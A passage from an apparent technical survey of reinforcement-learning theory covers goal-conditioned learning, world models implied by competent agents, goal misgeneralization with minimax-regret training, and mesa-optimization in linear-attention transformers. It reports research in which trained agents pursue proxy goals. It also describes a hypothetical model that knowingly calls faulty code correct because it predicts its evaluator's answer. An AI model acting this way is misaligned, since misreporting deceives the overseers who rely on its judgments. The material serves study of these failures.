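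One remedy is to keep only the segments in which the agent reached the goal it was told to reach, at the time it was told to. The update then multiplies the old policy for each goal by that policy's chances of success. This is an older algorithm called reward-weighted regression, which converges to the best policy even when transitions are random. In the example, the agent would throw overarm for "red" 98% of the time after ten rounds. The drawback is that it discards the throws that miss the commanded bin, which at the start are half of all throws.

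### Environments that are almost deterministic

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, asked when the original method does work. Their framework also covers Online Decision Transformers, which use much the same idea with a transformer network. They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and an exactly stored policy.

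If each action in each state has only one possible outcome, the policy is optimal after a single round. As with the bins, an action that once led to the goal in h steps can always do so again, so every relabelled example is a correct answer. The guarantee requires the initial policy to give every action some chance, and it covers only states and commands that come up in practice and that the agent can fulfil.

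Few environments are perfectly deterministic, so the analysis also covers small amounts of noise. After any finite number of rounds, the agent's success is a continuous function of the transition probabilities at every deterministic environment, so a little noise reduces success only a little. In the two-state example with α = 0.99, relabelling gives a success rate of about 0.98 when the best possible is 0.99. The policy itself can change abruptly, because a tiny disturbance can alter how often the agent takes each of two actions that are equally good without noise. This hardly matters because both actions are nearly optimal.

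Their results for infinitely many rounds need either an extra condition or a change to the algorithm. One version puts a condition on the states and commands with which episodes begin, and another requires the deterministic environment to have only one optimal policy. A third needs neither condition but mixes a little random choice into the policy after each round. Near some nondeterministic environments, success can change abruptly when the transition probabilities change slightly.

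The command can also specify a return instead of a place, such as "collect a total reward of 10". According to Štrupl and colleagues, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) analyzed in detail one round of this method on a fixed set of recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments the agent's expected return equals the return it is asked for.

When outcomes are random, an agent told to get a high return can end up choosing actions that produced that return only by luck. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so an agent told to get 10 always gambles, and gets 1 on average. Some implementations make this more likely because they draw their commands from the highest recorded returns.

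### Policy, goal and world model

A policy that succeeds at enough different goals also reveals how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how any two of policy, goal and world model determine the third. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's theorem covers the remaining case, inferring a world model from a policy and its goals. The world model here is an estimate of every transition probability in the environment.

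The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault", and the agent succeeds if it completes either one.

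An agent is "bounded", with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if for every goal of depth at most n,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability any policy could achieve).

The definition requires competence but not rationality, and it places no conditions on how the agent works inside or how it was trained. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. The observer can then estimate any transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

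√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.075. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 satisfies the same bound if its maximum depth is 901, so even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if it keeps some competence over long enough sequences. Rare transitions are an exception. For P = 0.01, with the original δ and n, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent's choices may not reveal whether such a transition can happen at all.

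### Asking either-or questions

The proof consists of an algorithm that offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose the agent can step back out of the end cells of the four-cell row, so that episodes never end, and the floor of cell 3 is slippery again, so a step right from there succeeds with probability 0.8. The observer wants to find this number. The agent starts in cell 2 and receives a goal with two alternatives:

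- step left first, then try the slippery step 10 times and succeed at most k times
- step right first, then try the slippery step 10 times and succeed more than k times.

The agent can't control the outcome of a try, so it does best by picking the likelier alternative, and its first move shows which one it picked. At k = 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 0.32, so an optimal agent steps right. At k = 8, the chance of at most 8 successes is 0.62, so it steps left. The agent switches at 8 successes out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.8.

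An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. With δ = 0.5, the agent may pick any alternative that is at least half as likely as the other, so it could still step right at k = 8 and switch only at 9, which would make the estimate 0.9. More tries give a finer scale but require deeper goals, and 10 tries already make a goal of depth 21.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm's average error was still only 0.032 for the most experienced agents with the depth set to 100, compared with 0.156 for the least experienced. The agents planned with explicit models that the algorithm had no access to, so the experiment shows that the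 algorithm can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't show that agents built without an explicit model would still have a model.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, because an enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would encode the same probabilities.

The result requires goals that look more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal myopic agent, whose goals concern only the state that follows its first action, reveals nothing about the value of any transition probability. To choose between two throws, such an agent needs to know only which is more likely to hit the red bin. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.02 and 0.01.

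### Using the recovered model to infer goals

Inverse reinforcement learning needs accurate transition probabilities, and the theorem suggests a way to get them. An observer could give a competent agent many known goals, work out the transition probabilities from its choices, and use them to interpret behaviour whose goal is unknown. A policy for a single goal would not be enough to identify the environment.

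The recovered probabilities describe the real environment, which the agent may misunderstand. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is competent by the standards of its own beliefs, the observer can use the same questions to recover those beliefs, with the same error bound. Knowing the agent's beliefs would help in cases like the one Bellot and colleagues study, where the observer can't see the agent's internal model.

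But the procedure assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given, so it can't also show that the agent does so. An agent that always picks the less likely alternative would immediately choose "at most 0 successes", and the observer would conclude that the slippery step never works. A question with k = 10 would expose this agent, because it would choose to succeed more than 10 times in 10 tries, which is impossible in any environment.

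Other failures are harder to detect. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that when an agent performs badly on a whole set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy performs well on all of them. Someone who sees only the policy therefore can't tell whether the agent is bad at pursuing these goals or good at pursuing them in a world that works differently.

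### Agents that are competent at only some goals

Real agents are seldom competent at every goal. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent without memory is even slightly worse than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 500 independent sub-goals does less than 1% as well as possible on the whole sequence.

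They therefore examine one transition at a time. For each one, they use only goals whose best achievable success depends on that transition's probability and no other. The agent chooses between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n tries, for each r from 0 to n − 1. If it has a failure rate of at most δ on these goals, with δ below 0.5, the error in the estimate of P is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

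For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.037, half the earlier figure. But the second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so the bound of Richens and colleagues is tighter for n above about 530.

A tester certifies a transition by checking that its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's answers, so the tester must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. The method can therefore show where an agent's implied model is right, but it can't replace a missing model of the environment. In a 625-state maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at transitions that failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but it often got stuck in loops when told to fetch the pen and write on the paper.

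Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that randomize their choices, proving that they too must encode a world model if their failure rate is below one half. The proof fails at exactly one half because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives does at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet its choices don't show which alternative is more likely.

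Cifuentes also found that much simpler questions are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. On the slippery floor, seven successes in a row have a probability of 0.21 and a single failure has a probability of 0.2, so an optimal agent chooses the seven successes. Eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.17, so it chooses the single failure instead. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

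The result for random policies holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. This is plausible because an agent with no deadline can wander at random until it has made enough tries, and needs to know the transition probability only to choose its first move. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without encoding the hidden transitions.

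## When does training guarantee the intended goal in new environments?

A policy trained on a single reward function receives no command that states its goal, so it may competently pursue a proxy goal in situations that were rare or absent in training. In one formal model, researchers have proved when ordinary training allows this goal misgeneralization and what kind of training would rule it out.

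### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of trained neural networks pursuing the wrong goal in new environments. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

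Different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent consisted of a policy and a "critic" that estimated the value of each situation. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though this took it away from where the critic's estimates were highest.

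*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) emphasised that this can happen even when the designer has specified the goal correctly. It therefore differs from exploiting a badly written reward, where the agent scores well on that reward. The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on.

Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization, the agent's behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some reward function than like an arbitrary fixed policy, and the reward it earns must be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally defined "low", and a theorem about goal misgeneralization needs a numerical threshold for it.

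### Levels and proxy goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as one particular Markov decision process (MDP), such as a maze with its walls and cheese in fixed places. Training and deployment draw levels from different probability distributions, and the policy can observe which level it is in. The true goal is the reward function used in training, and the proxy goal is some other reward function. Both are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1.

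They classify levels by what pursuing the proxy would cost:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C.

Suppose the true goal in the four cells is to reach the coin and the proxy goal is to reach cell 4. The level is non-distinguishing when the coin is in cell 4. If the coin is in cell 1, the best policy for the proxy earns 0 on the true goal, where 0.95 is possible, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.95.

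The comparison runs in only one direction because the question is whether training in a level discourages pursuit of the proxy. This one-way comparison also handles a proxy reward that is zero everywhere. Every behavior is optimal under that reward, so any level where an agent can do badly on the intended goal is distinguishing.

Because the definition of a distinguishing level uses the word "some", a level can count as distinguishing even if a mouse whose goal is to reach the corner might still happen to eat the cheese. For example, if walls cut the mouse off from the corner, every path is equally good for that goal, including paths that avoid the cheese.

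The risk arises when the distribution of levels shifts between training and deployment. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a high average return is not enough

Standard training aims for the highest expected return over the training levels but in practice falls slightly short. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if α ≤ ε, some ε-optimal policy is exactly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but loses more than βC of the true return there.

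The proof constructs such a policy. In each distinguishing level, the policy acts in a way that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C on the true goal. In every other level, it acts in any way that is optimal for the proxy, which is also optimal for the true goal. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

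For example, suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of training and 90% of deployment, with ε = 0.02 and C = 0.5. A policy can come within 0.02 of the best training score and still lose more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment. The losses below are for the four cells, with the coin in cell 1 in the distinguishing levels.

| Policy | Average loss in training | Average loss in deployment | Loss in the worst level |
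|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to cell 4 | 0.0095 | 0.855 | 0.95 |

A training process that can't tell apart scores of 0.95 and 0.9405 might stop at either policy.

Perfect optimisation would rule out going to cell 4 when the coin is in cell 1, but only if α is above 0. A policy with the highest expected return must be optimal in every level that training includes, however rarely. If α is 0, the two policies in the table have identical training scores, so perfect optimisation would not distinguish between them.

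When α is larger than ε, the same arithmetic gives a weak guarantee. An ε-optimal policy can lose at most ε/α on average in the distinguishing training levels, which is 0.2 if α is 10% and ε is 0.02. But the levels where the loss is concentrated may be more common in deployment.

### Training against the worst level

The alternative is to train with an objective called minimax expected regret. For each policy, an adversary picks the distribution of levels with the highest expected regret, and training aims to minimize this maximum. The second theorem is that every policy within ε of the minimum loses at most ε of the true return in deployment, for any deployment distribution over the same levels. With the numbers above, the loss is at most 0.02, when it otherwise could be more than 0.45.

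Because a policy can depend on the level, a single policy could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose. The deployment distribution is one of these, so the policy's expected regret there is also at most ε.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse: a policy that is within ε of optimal under every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. The two conditions are therefore equivalent, so the theorem's premise is already as strong as its conclusion. Because an adversary can put all its weight on one level, a policy within 0.02 of minimax regret must do almost perfectly on every level, which is far harder than getting within 0.02 of the best average return. The theorem supports minimax regret as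 the right training objective, but it does not show that any training method will achieve it.

Like the convergence theorems for tables, it also concerns only returns, not what happens inside the agent.

The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise the agent's return. An adversary that minimises return can choose levels where the agent cannot reach the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in these levels, so the agent learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such an adversary, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of its collection in most runs, up from about 18% in the generator that always put the cheese in the corner. The agents failed even in ordinary levels. Regret in an unsolvable level is 0, so maximising regret does not favour choosing it.

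### When the agent cannot see the level

If the agent can't tell levels apart, there may be no policy that acts optimally in all of them. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 or cell 4 and the agent can't see it. The policy with the smallest maximum regret steps to the nearest end, left from cell 2 and right from cell 3. Its return is 0.5 wherever the coin is, which is 0.45 less than the best return for an agent that guesses right.

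Now suppose that in deployment the coin is always in cell 4. Going right would earn 0.95, but the minimax policy still earns 0.5. The general guarantee therefore has an extra term, and bounds the loss in deployment by ε plus the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst case minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. The extra term is 0.45 here. If deployment instead puts the coin in each end cell half the time, regret of 0.45 is unavoidable there too, so the extra term is zero.

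### Experiments with a mouse in a maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three gridworlds, in which a mouse moves through random mazes of 13 by 13 squares. For each gridworld, they wrote one generator for mostly distinguishing levels and another for levels that were at least approximately non-distinguishing. They trained agents on mixtures of the two, in which the share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested them on distinguishing levels.

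| Task | Reward for | Proxy goal | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reaching the cheese | reaching the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | reaching the cheese | reaching the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | opening chests | collecting keys too | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

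They compared three methods. Domain randomization, the standard method, trains on fresh levels from the mixture. Prioritized level replay also draws levels from the mixture, but it estimates the agent's regret in each and trains only on a stored collection of those with the highest regret. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. These edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the collection.

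Each adversary needs a value for the best possible return to calculate regret. One version calculated it exactly, using an algorithm that solves the maze. The other estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, which is possible even when no such algorithm exists.

With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalization. The share needed evidently varies a lot between tasks.

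The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels in the mixture were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. With the adversaries, distinguishing levels usually made up a far larger share of training than of the mixture, as the theory predicts.

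Low scores alone wouldn't prove goal misgeneralization, since an incompetent agent also scores badly. But the agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they needed.

Longer training also gives an agent more experience of rare levels, and it should reduce ε too. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

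### Where regret-based training still failed

Most of the regret-based methods also had a threshold. When distinguishing levels were rarer than this, the adversary found too few of them and the agent learned the proxy. Even some fairly successful agents failed to get the cheese when it was on particular squares, in tests that moved only the cheese and kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed.

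The clearest failure was in the keys and chests environment, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from past returns. In levels with only three chests, an agent rarely opens many by luck, so its best past return was low, and so was the estimated regret.

This kind of estimate can fail in the four-cell example. An agent that always heads for cell 4 earns 0 when the coin is in cell 1. If it has never found the coin there, its best past return is also 0. The estimated regret is then 0, although the true regret is 0.95, so the adversary discards a level the agent needs for training.

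### What the guarantee assumes

The second theorem applies only to deployment distributions over levels that the adversary can choose. If the training simulator always puts the coin in cell 4, the adversary cannot put it anywhere else. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to any square, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the mixture. The edits supplied the missing levels, but only because someone had allowed them to move the cheese. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is, but must make the range of levels wide enough to include some where the proxy fails.

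Some evidence suggests that a narrower range of training levels can be enough. In one experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing training levels was always within a limited region around the corner, but in the test levels it could be anywhere. Regret-based training still led to the right behaviour in some cases, while domain randomization scored poorly for every region size. The theorem doesn't cover this result because many of the test levels were absent from training.

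The reward also has to be correct in rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have checked. Suppose a bug in the reward code gives 1 for entering cell 4 even when the coin is in cell 1. If that layout is rare, the bug would barely affect ordinary training. But under the faulty reward, an agent that heads for the coin has a regret of 0.95 in that layout, so an adversary would train the agent on it until the agent walked away from the coin.

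Finally, the adversary must find levels where the agent's regret is close to the highest possible. If the regret on those levels is only within δ of the maximum, the bound on loss in deployment rises from ε to ε + δ. For example, a shortfall of 0.1 raises a bound of 0.02 to 0.12. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states a related guarantee, that the agent can solve every solvable level. This holds if the agent and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy, but actual training may not reach one.

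Strong adversaries are hard to build because computing exact regret requires knowing the optimal policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments, where practical methods use rough substitutes. Its own method instead trains the agent on levels that it sometimes solves but has not mastered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this rule as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. The rule has an obvious weakness for that purpose, since it would skip a level that the agent never solves because it always walks away from the coin.

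They hope adversaries will improve along with agents, because a more capable system should also be better at finding levels with high regret. This is a conjecture about future methods, and the failure in keys and chests shows that a more flexible adversary can do worse when its regret estimates are biased.

### When training cannot tell two goals apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine the case where no training situation distinguishes the goals. They say a training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. The two functions diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U. Like the older definitions, this one sets no numerical threshold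 for "very bad".

They then prove that training may output an agent that misgeneralizes if it may output any agent that is optimal for U in training and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ. The proof considers an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so training may output it. Under the distribution where the two goals diverge, it competently pursues the wrong one. For example, if the coin is always in cell 4 during training, this could be an agent that heads for cell 4. Similarly, a reward inferred from watching an expert in only one environment may not transfer to another, although in this proof the learner is the agent being trained rather than an observer.

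Friedl and colleagues apply the result to training an AI to answer questions honestly. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes on the training examples, but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then have the same optimal policies in training. On harder code, an agent with the second goal would knowingly call some faulty code correct.

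Adding the harder code to the training set would not help if the engineer still provides the labels. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal for the feedback gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. Adding the harder code would therefore make certain a failure that was previously only possible. Minimax regret has the same limitation, because it needs a correct reward in the levels the adversary finds.

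The impossibility result assumes that training is "indifferent" between agents that do equally well. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, as far as the developers can tell, training might output either agent. Developers could avoid the conclusion if they knew that their method favours one goal over the other, or if they gave feedback on the agent's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

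### Which of the possible goals does a network learn?

In their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with the wrong goal can score almost perfectly in training. They don't prove that training will find that policy, so the same question remains open. Which policy training finds depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

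In the dish experiment, the mouse's input consisted of several grids, and the researchers deliberately showed the dish's position in six of them and the cheese's in only one. When they showed the dish in only one grid, even domain randomization fairly often led to the right goal with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail, though they changed neither the reward nor the share of distinguishing levels. The regret-based methods did about equally well however many copies there were.

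Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these biases systematically. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage with a different object. Finally, they tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

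The agents had largely consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together, although training had given them no reason to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in their maze game, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A preference for shape or colour therefore may not carry over from one set of objects and networks to another.

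The order of the two training stages could also change what the agent ended up pursuing. Agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It represents the agent's preferences as a few numbers and simulates how reward would change them at each stage of training. Its predictions were accurate even for kinds of training history not used to fit it. The model could give developers a reason to expect one goal over another when both are consistent with the training reward, but it has been fitted only to small maze-solving networks and comes with no bound on its error elsewhere.

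## Has a trained network's internal objective ever been derived exactly?

In the settings so far, an observer infers a goal from behaviour or from a table whose entries have a known meaning. For one very simple kind of neural network, researchers have solved the training process and derived the computation it produces, which is a step of gradient descent on a loss. The trained network performs this step separately for each input, while its own parameters stay fixed.

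### How one layer can learn from a sequence

The network's task is to predict sequences. Each sequence starts at a random x(1) and follows the rule x(t+1) = W·x(t), where x(t) is a list of numbers and W is a matrix. W differs from sequence to sequence, so the network has to estimate it from the earlier elements of that sequence.

The network is a simplified transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention layer combines information from different positions in the sequence. It computes a "key" and a "value" for each position so far and a "query" for the current one. It then multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results. This is called linear attention, and it omits the softmax that standard attention applies to the dot products, which makes the layer simple enough to solve.

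Suppose each position holds an element together with the one before it. The layer's weights can then make the keys x(i), the values ηx(i+1) and the query x(t), for some positive number η. The output is

Σ ηx(i+1) · (x(i)ᵀx(t)) = [ η Σ x(i+1)x(i)ᵀ ] x(t),

where the sum runs over the pairs of neighbouring elements seen so far. The matrix in square brackets plays the part of W, so we can call it Ŵ.

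The same matrix comes out of a least-squares problem. To find the matrix Φ that best fits the sequence so far, one would minimise

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖x(i+1) − Φx(i)‖².

The gradient is −Σ (x(i+1) − Φx(i))x(i)ᵀ, which equals −Σ x(i+1)x(i)ᵀ at Φ = 0. A gradient descent step of size η from Φ = 0 gives Ŵ = η Σ x(i+1)x(i)ᵀ. The layer never calculates L, but its prediction is exactly the one this step would give.

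In the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, W is 0.5. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. With η = 0.8, Ŵ is 0.5, and the layer correctly predicts 0.125 as the next term. But this step size works only for sequences of this magnitude. For 2, 1, 0.5, the sum is 2.5, so the same η gives a Ŵ of 2, which is four times too large.

### From a construction to trained networks

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that training produces such weights, which their existence alone doesn't show. They called the resulting computation a mesa-optimizer, a term borrowed from Hubinger and colleagues. They trained networks only to predict the next element, using a new random W for every sequence.

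The evidence was strongest for a single linear layer. Its error fell to that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting matrix, and its weights had almost exactly the predicted pattern. For six linear layers, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. But von Oswald and colleagues found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimiser and turned to indirect evidence. For example, they could read the next element more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if each layer improved the estimate.

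The researchers also trained full transformers with softmax attention. As the sequence went on, a seven-layer network's error shrank almost exactly like that of seven steps of an optimiser they had designed. They had tuned the optimiser to predict well rather than to imitate the network. The behaviour matches closely, but different computations can produce similar errors.

### When training provably finds the solution

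*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof for one linear layer. In its sequences, W is diagonal with entries of absolute value 1, so each coordinate's size never changes. This rules out the halving sequence above. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exact expected loss. The weights start at zero except for two diagonal blocks, which are the identity matrix multiplied by numbers a and b respectively.

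The main condition concerns the first element, x(1). Certain products of its coordinates must average zero, which holds whenever the coordinates are independent, identically distributed and have mean zero, provided the moments the proof uses are finite. Under this condition, every weight that starts at zero and affects the prediction stays at zero. Only a and b change, and they follow the gradient flow of

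(c₂ − c₁ab)² / (2c₁),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the data. This function isn't convex, but Zheng and colleagues proved that the flow still reaches its minimum, at ab = c₂/c₁. The trained layer then performs one step of gradient descent on L, starting from zero, with step size ab/(t − 1).

The one-dimensional case shows which step size training selects. Here W is a single number w, and every element is as large as the first. Dividing the sum by t − 1 makes it an average, so Ŵ = ab · x(1)² · w. The squared error of the prediction is x(1)²(1 − ab · x(1)²)², and its expected value is lowest when

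ab = (average of x(1)⁴) / (average of x(1)⁶).

If x(1) has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², this is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²), and the average of Ŵ is w/5. Zheng and colleagues proved that in any number of dimensions, the trained layer's predictions also average a fifth of the true value when the training sequences are long. The step is so short because sequences with large elements dominate the squared error, and a longer step would badly overshoot on them. In one dimension, the layer's squared error is 40% of what it would be if it always predicted zero.

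The layer predicts correctly if every sequence requires the same step size. This happens, for instance, when x(1) has only one nonzero coordinate, whose value is always c or −c. The product ab then settles at 1/c², and Ŵx(t) approaches the true next element. Zheng and colleagues gave a necessary and sufficient condition for correct prediction, and noted that common distributions do not meet it.

When x(1) doesn't meet the condition, training can lead to a different computation. Zheng and colleagues studied sequences that always start with a list of ones, so products of coordinates no longer average zero. Off-diagonal weights then receive nonzero gradients, and the trained layer provably doesn't perform a plain gradient step on L unless the researchers block those gradients. In simulations without the block, the two weight matrices gained nonzero off-diagonal entries but kept strong diagonals.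 This suggests a gradient step that also rescales and mixes the coordinates, though that is still a conjecture. The proof covers only this one starting element.

### The two objectives compared

The type objection from the first section has a definite answer here, because we can write out both objectives in full.

| | Training objective | Least squares within a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns a number to | the network's weights | a matrix Φ |
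| Data | the whole distribution of sequences | the elements of one sequence so far |
| Errors counted | predictions of elements not yet seen | fits to steps already seen |
| Reduced by | gradient flow during training | one step on each input |

Without noise, the true W makes the least-squares loss zero and predicts the next element perfectly. With noise, the matrix that best fits the past elements generally differs from W, although W still gives the best predictions.

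Even without noise, training doesn't make the layer good at minimising L. In the one-dimensional normal example with σ = 1, ab is 0.2. If a sequence starts at 1, the layer's step leaves 64% of the initial least-squares loss. If it starts at 4, the step overshoots so far that the loss grows to nearly five times its initial value. Still, no one-step learner does better than this layer on the training objective.

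It is also unclear that L is the layer's objective at all. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) derives linear attention from a different loss, which in the present notation is

M(Φ) = −Σ x(i+1)ᵀΦx(i).

This loss is lower when predictions point in the same direction as the next element, and making Φ larger can lower it without limit. *SWGDN* (2026) instead describes linear attention as one gradient step from zero on squared error. Both descriptions are correct because the two losses have the same gradient at Φ = 0. For the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, that gradient is −0.625 for both losses, and a step of size 0.8 gives Φ = 0.5.

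A second step would distinguish squared error from M. Under squared error the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the estimate stays there, while under M it moves on to 1. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction between designs that update their estimate at each element. In those designs, squared error adds a correction for what the estimate already predicts. A layer that takes only one step from zero has no such correction. Its computation is known exactly, but its objective is ambiguous, just as a reward function is ambiguous to an observer who knows only the policy.

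### Noise, depth and softmax

A single linear layer is no longer enough when noise is added to the sequences. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, studied x(t+1) = Wx(t) + noise, with the eigenvalues of W between 0 and 1. In one dimension, the elements' average squared size approaches the noise variance divided by 1 − w², so the right step size depends on the unknown w. If the noise variance is 1, a step of 0.75 is right for w = 0.5, but when w = 0.9 the same step estimates w as about 3.55. Cole and colleagues proved that for a slightly simplified layer, no choice of weights brings the worst-case error to zero, however long the sequence. They also constructed deeper networks whose error does go to zero, using a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. They left open whether training finds these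 networks.

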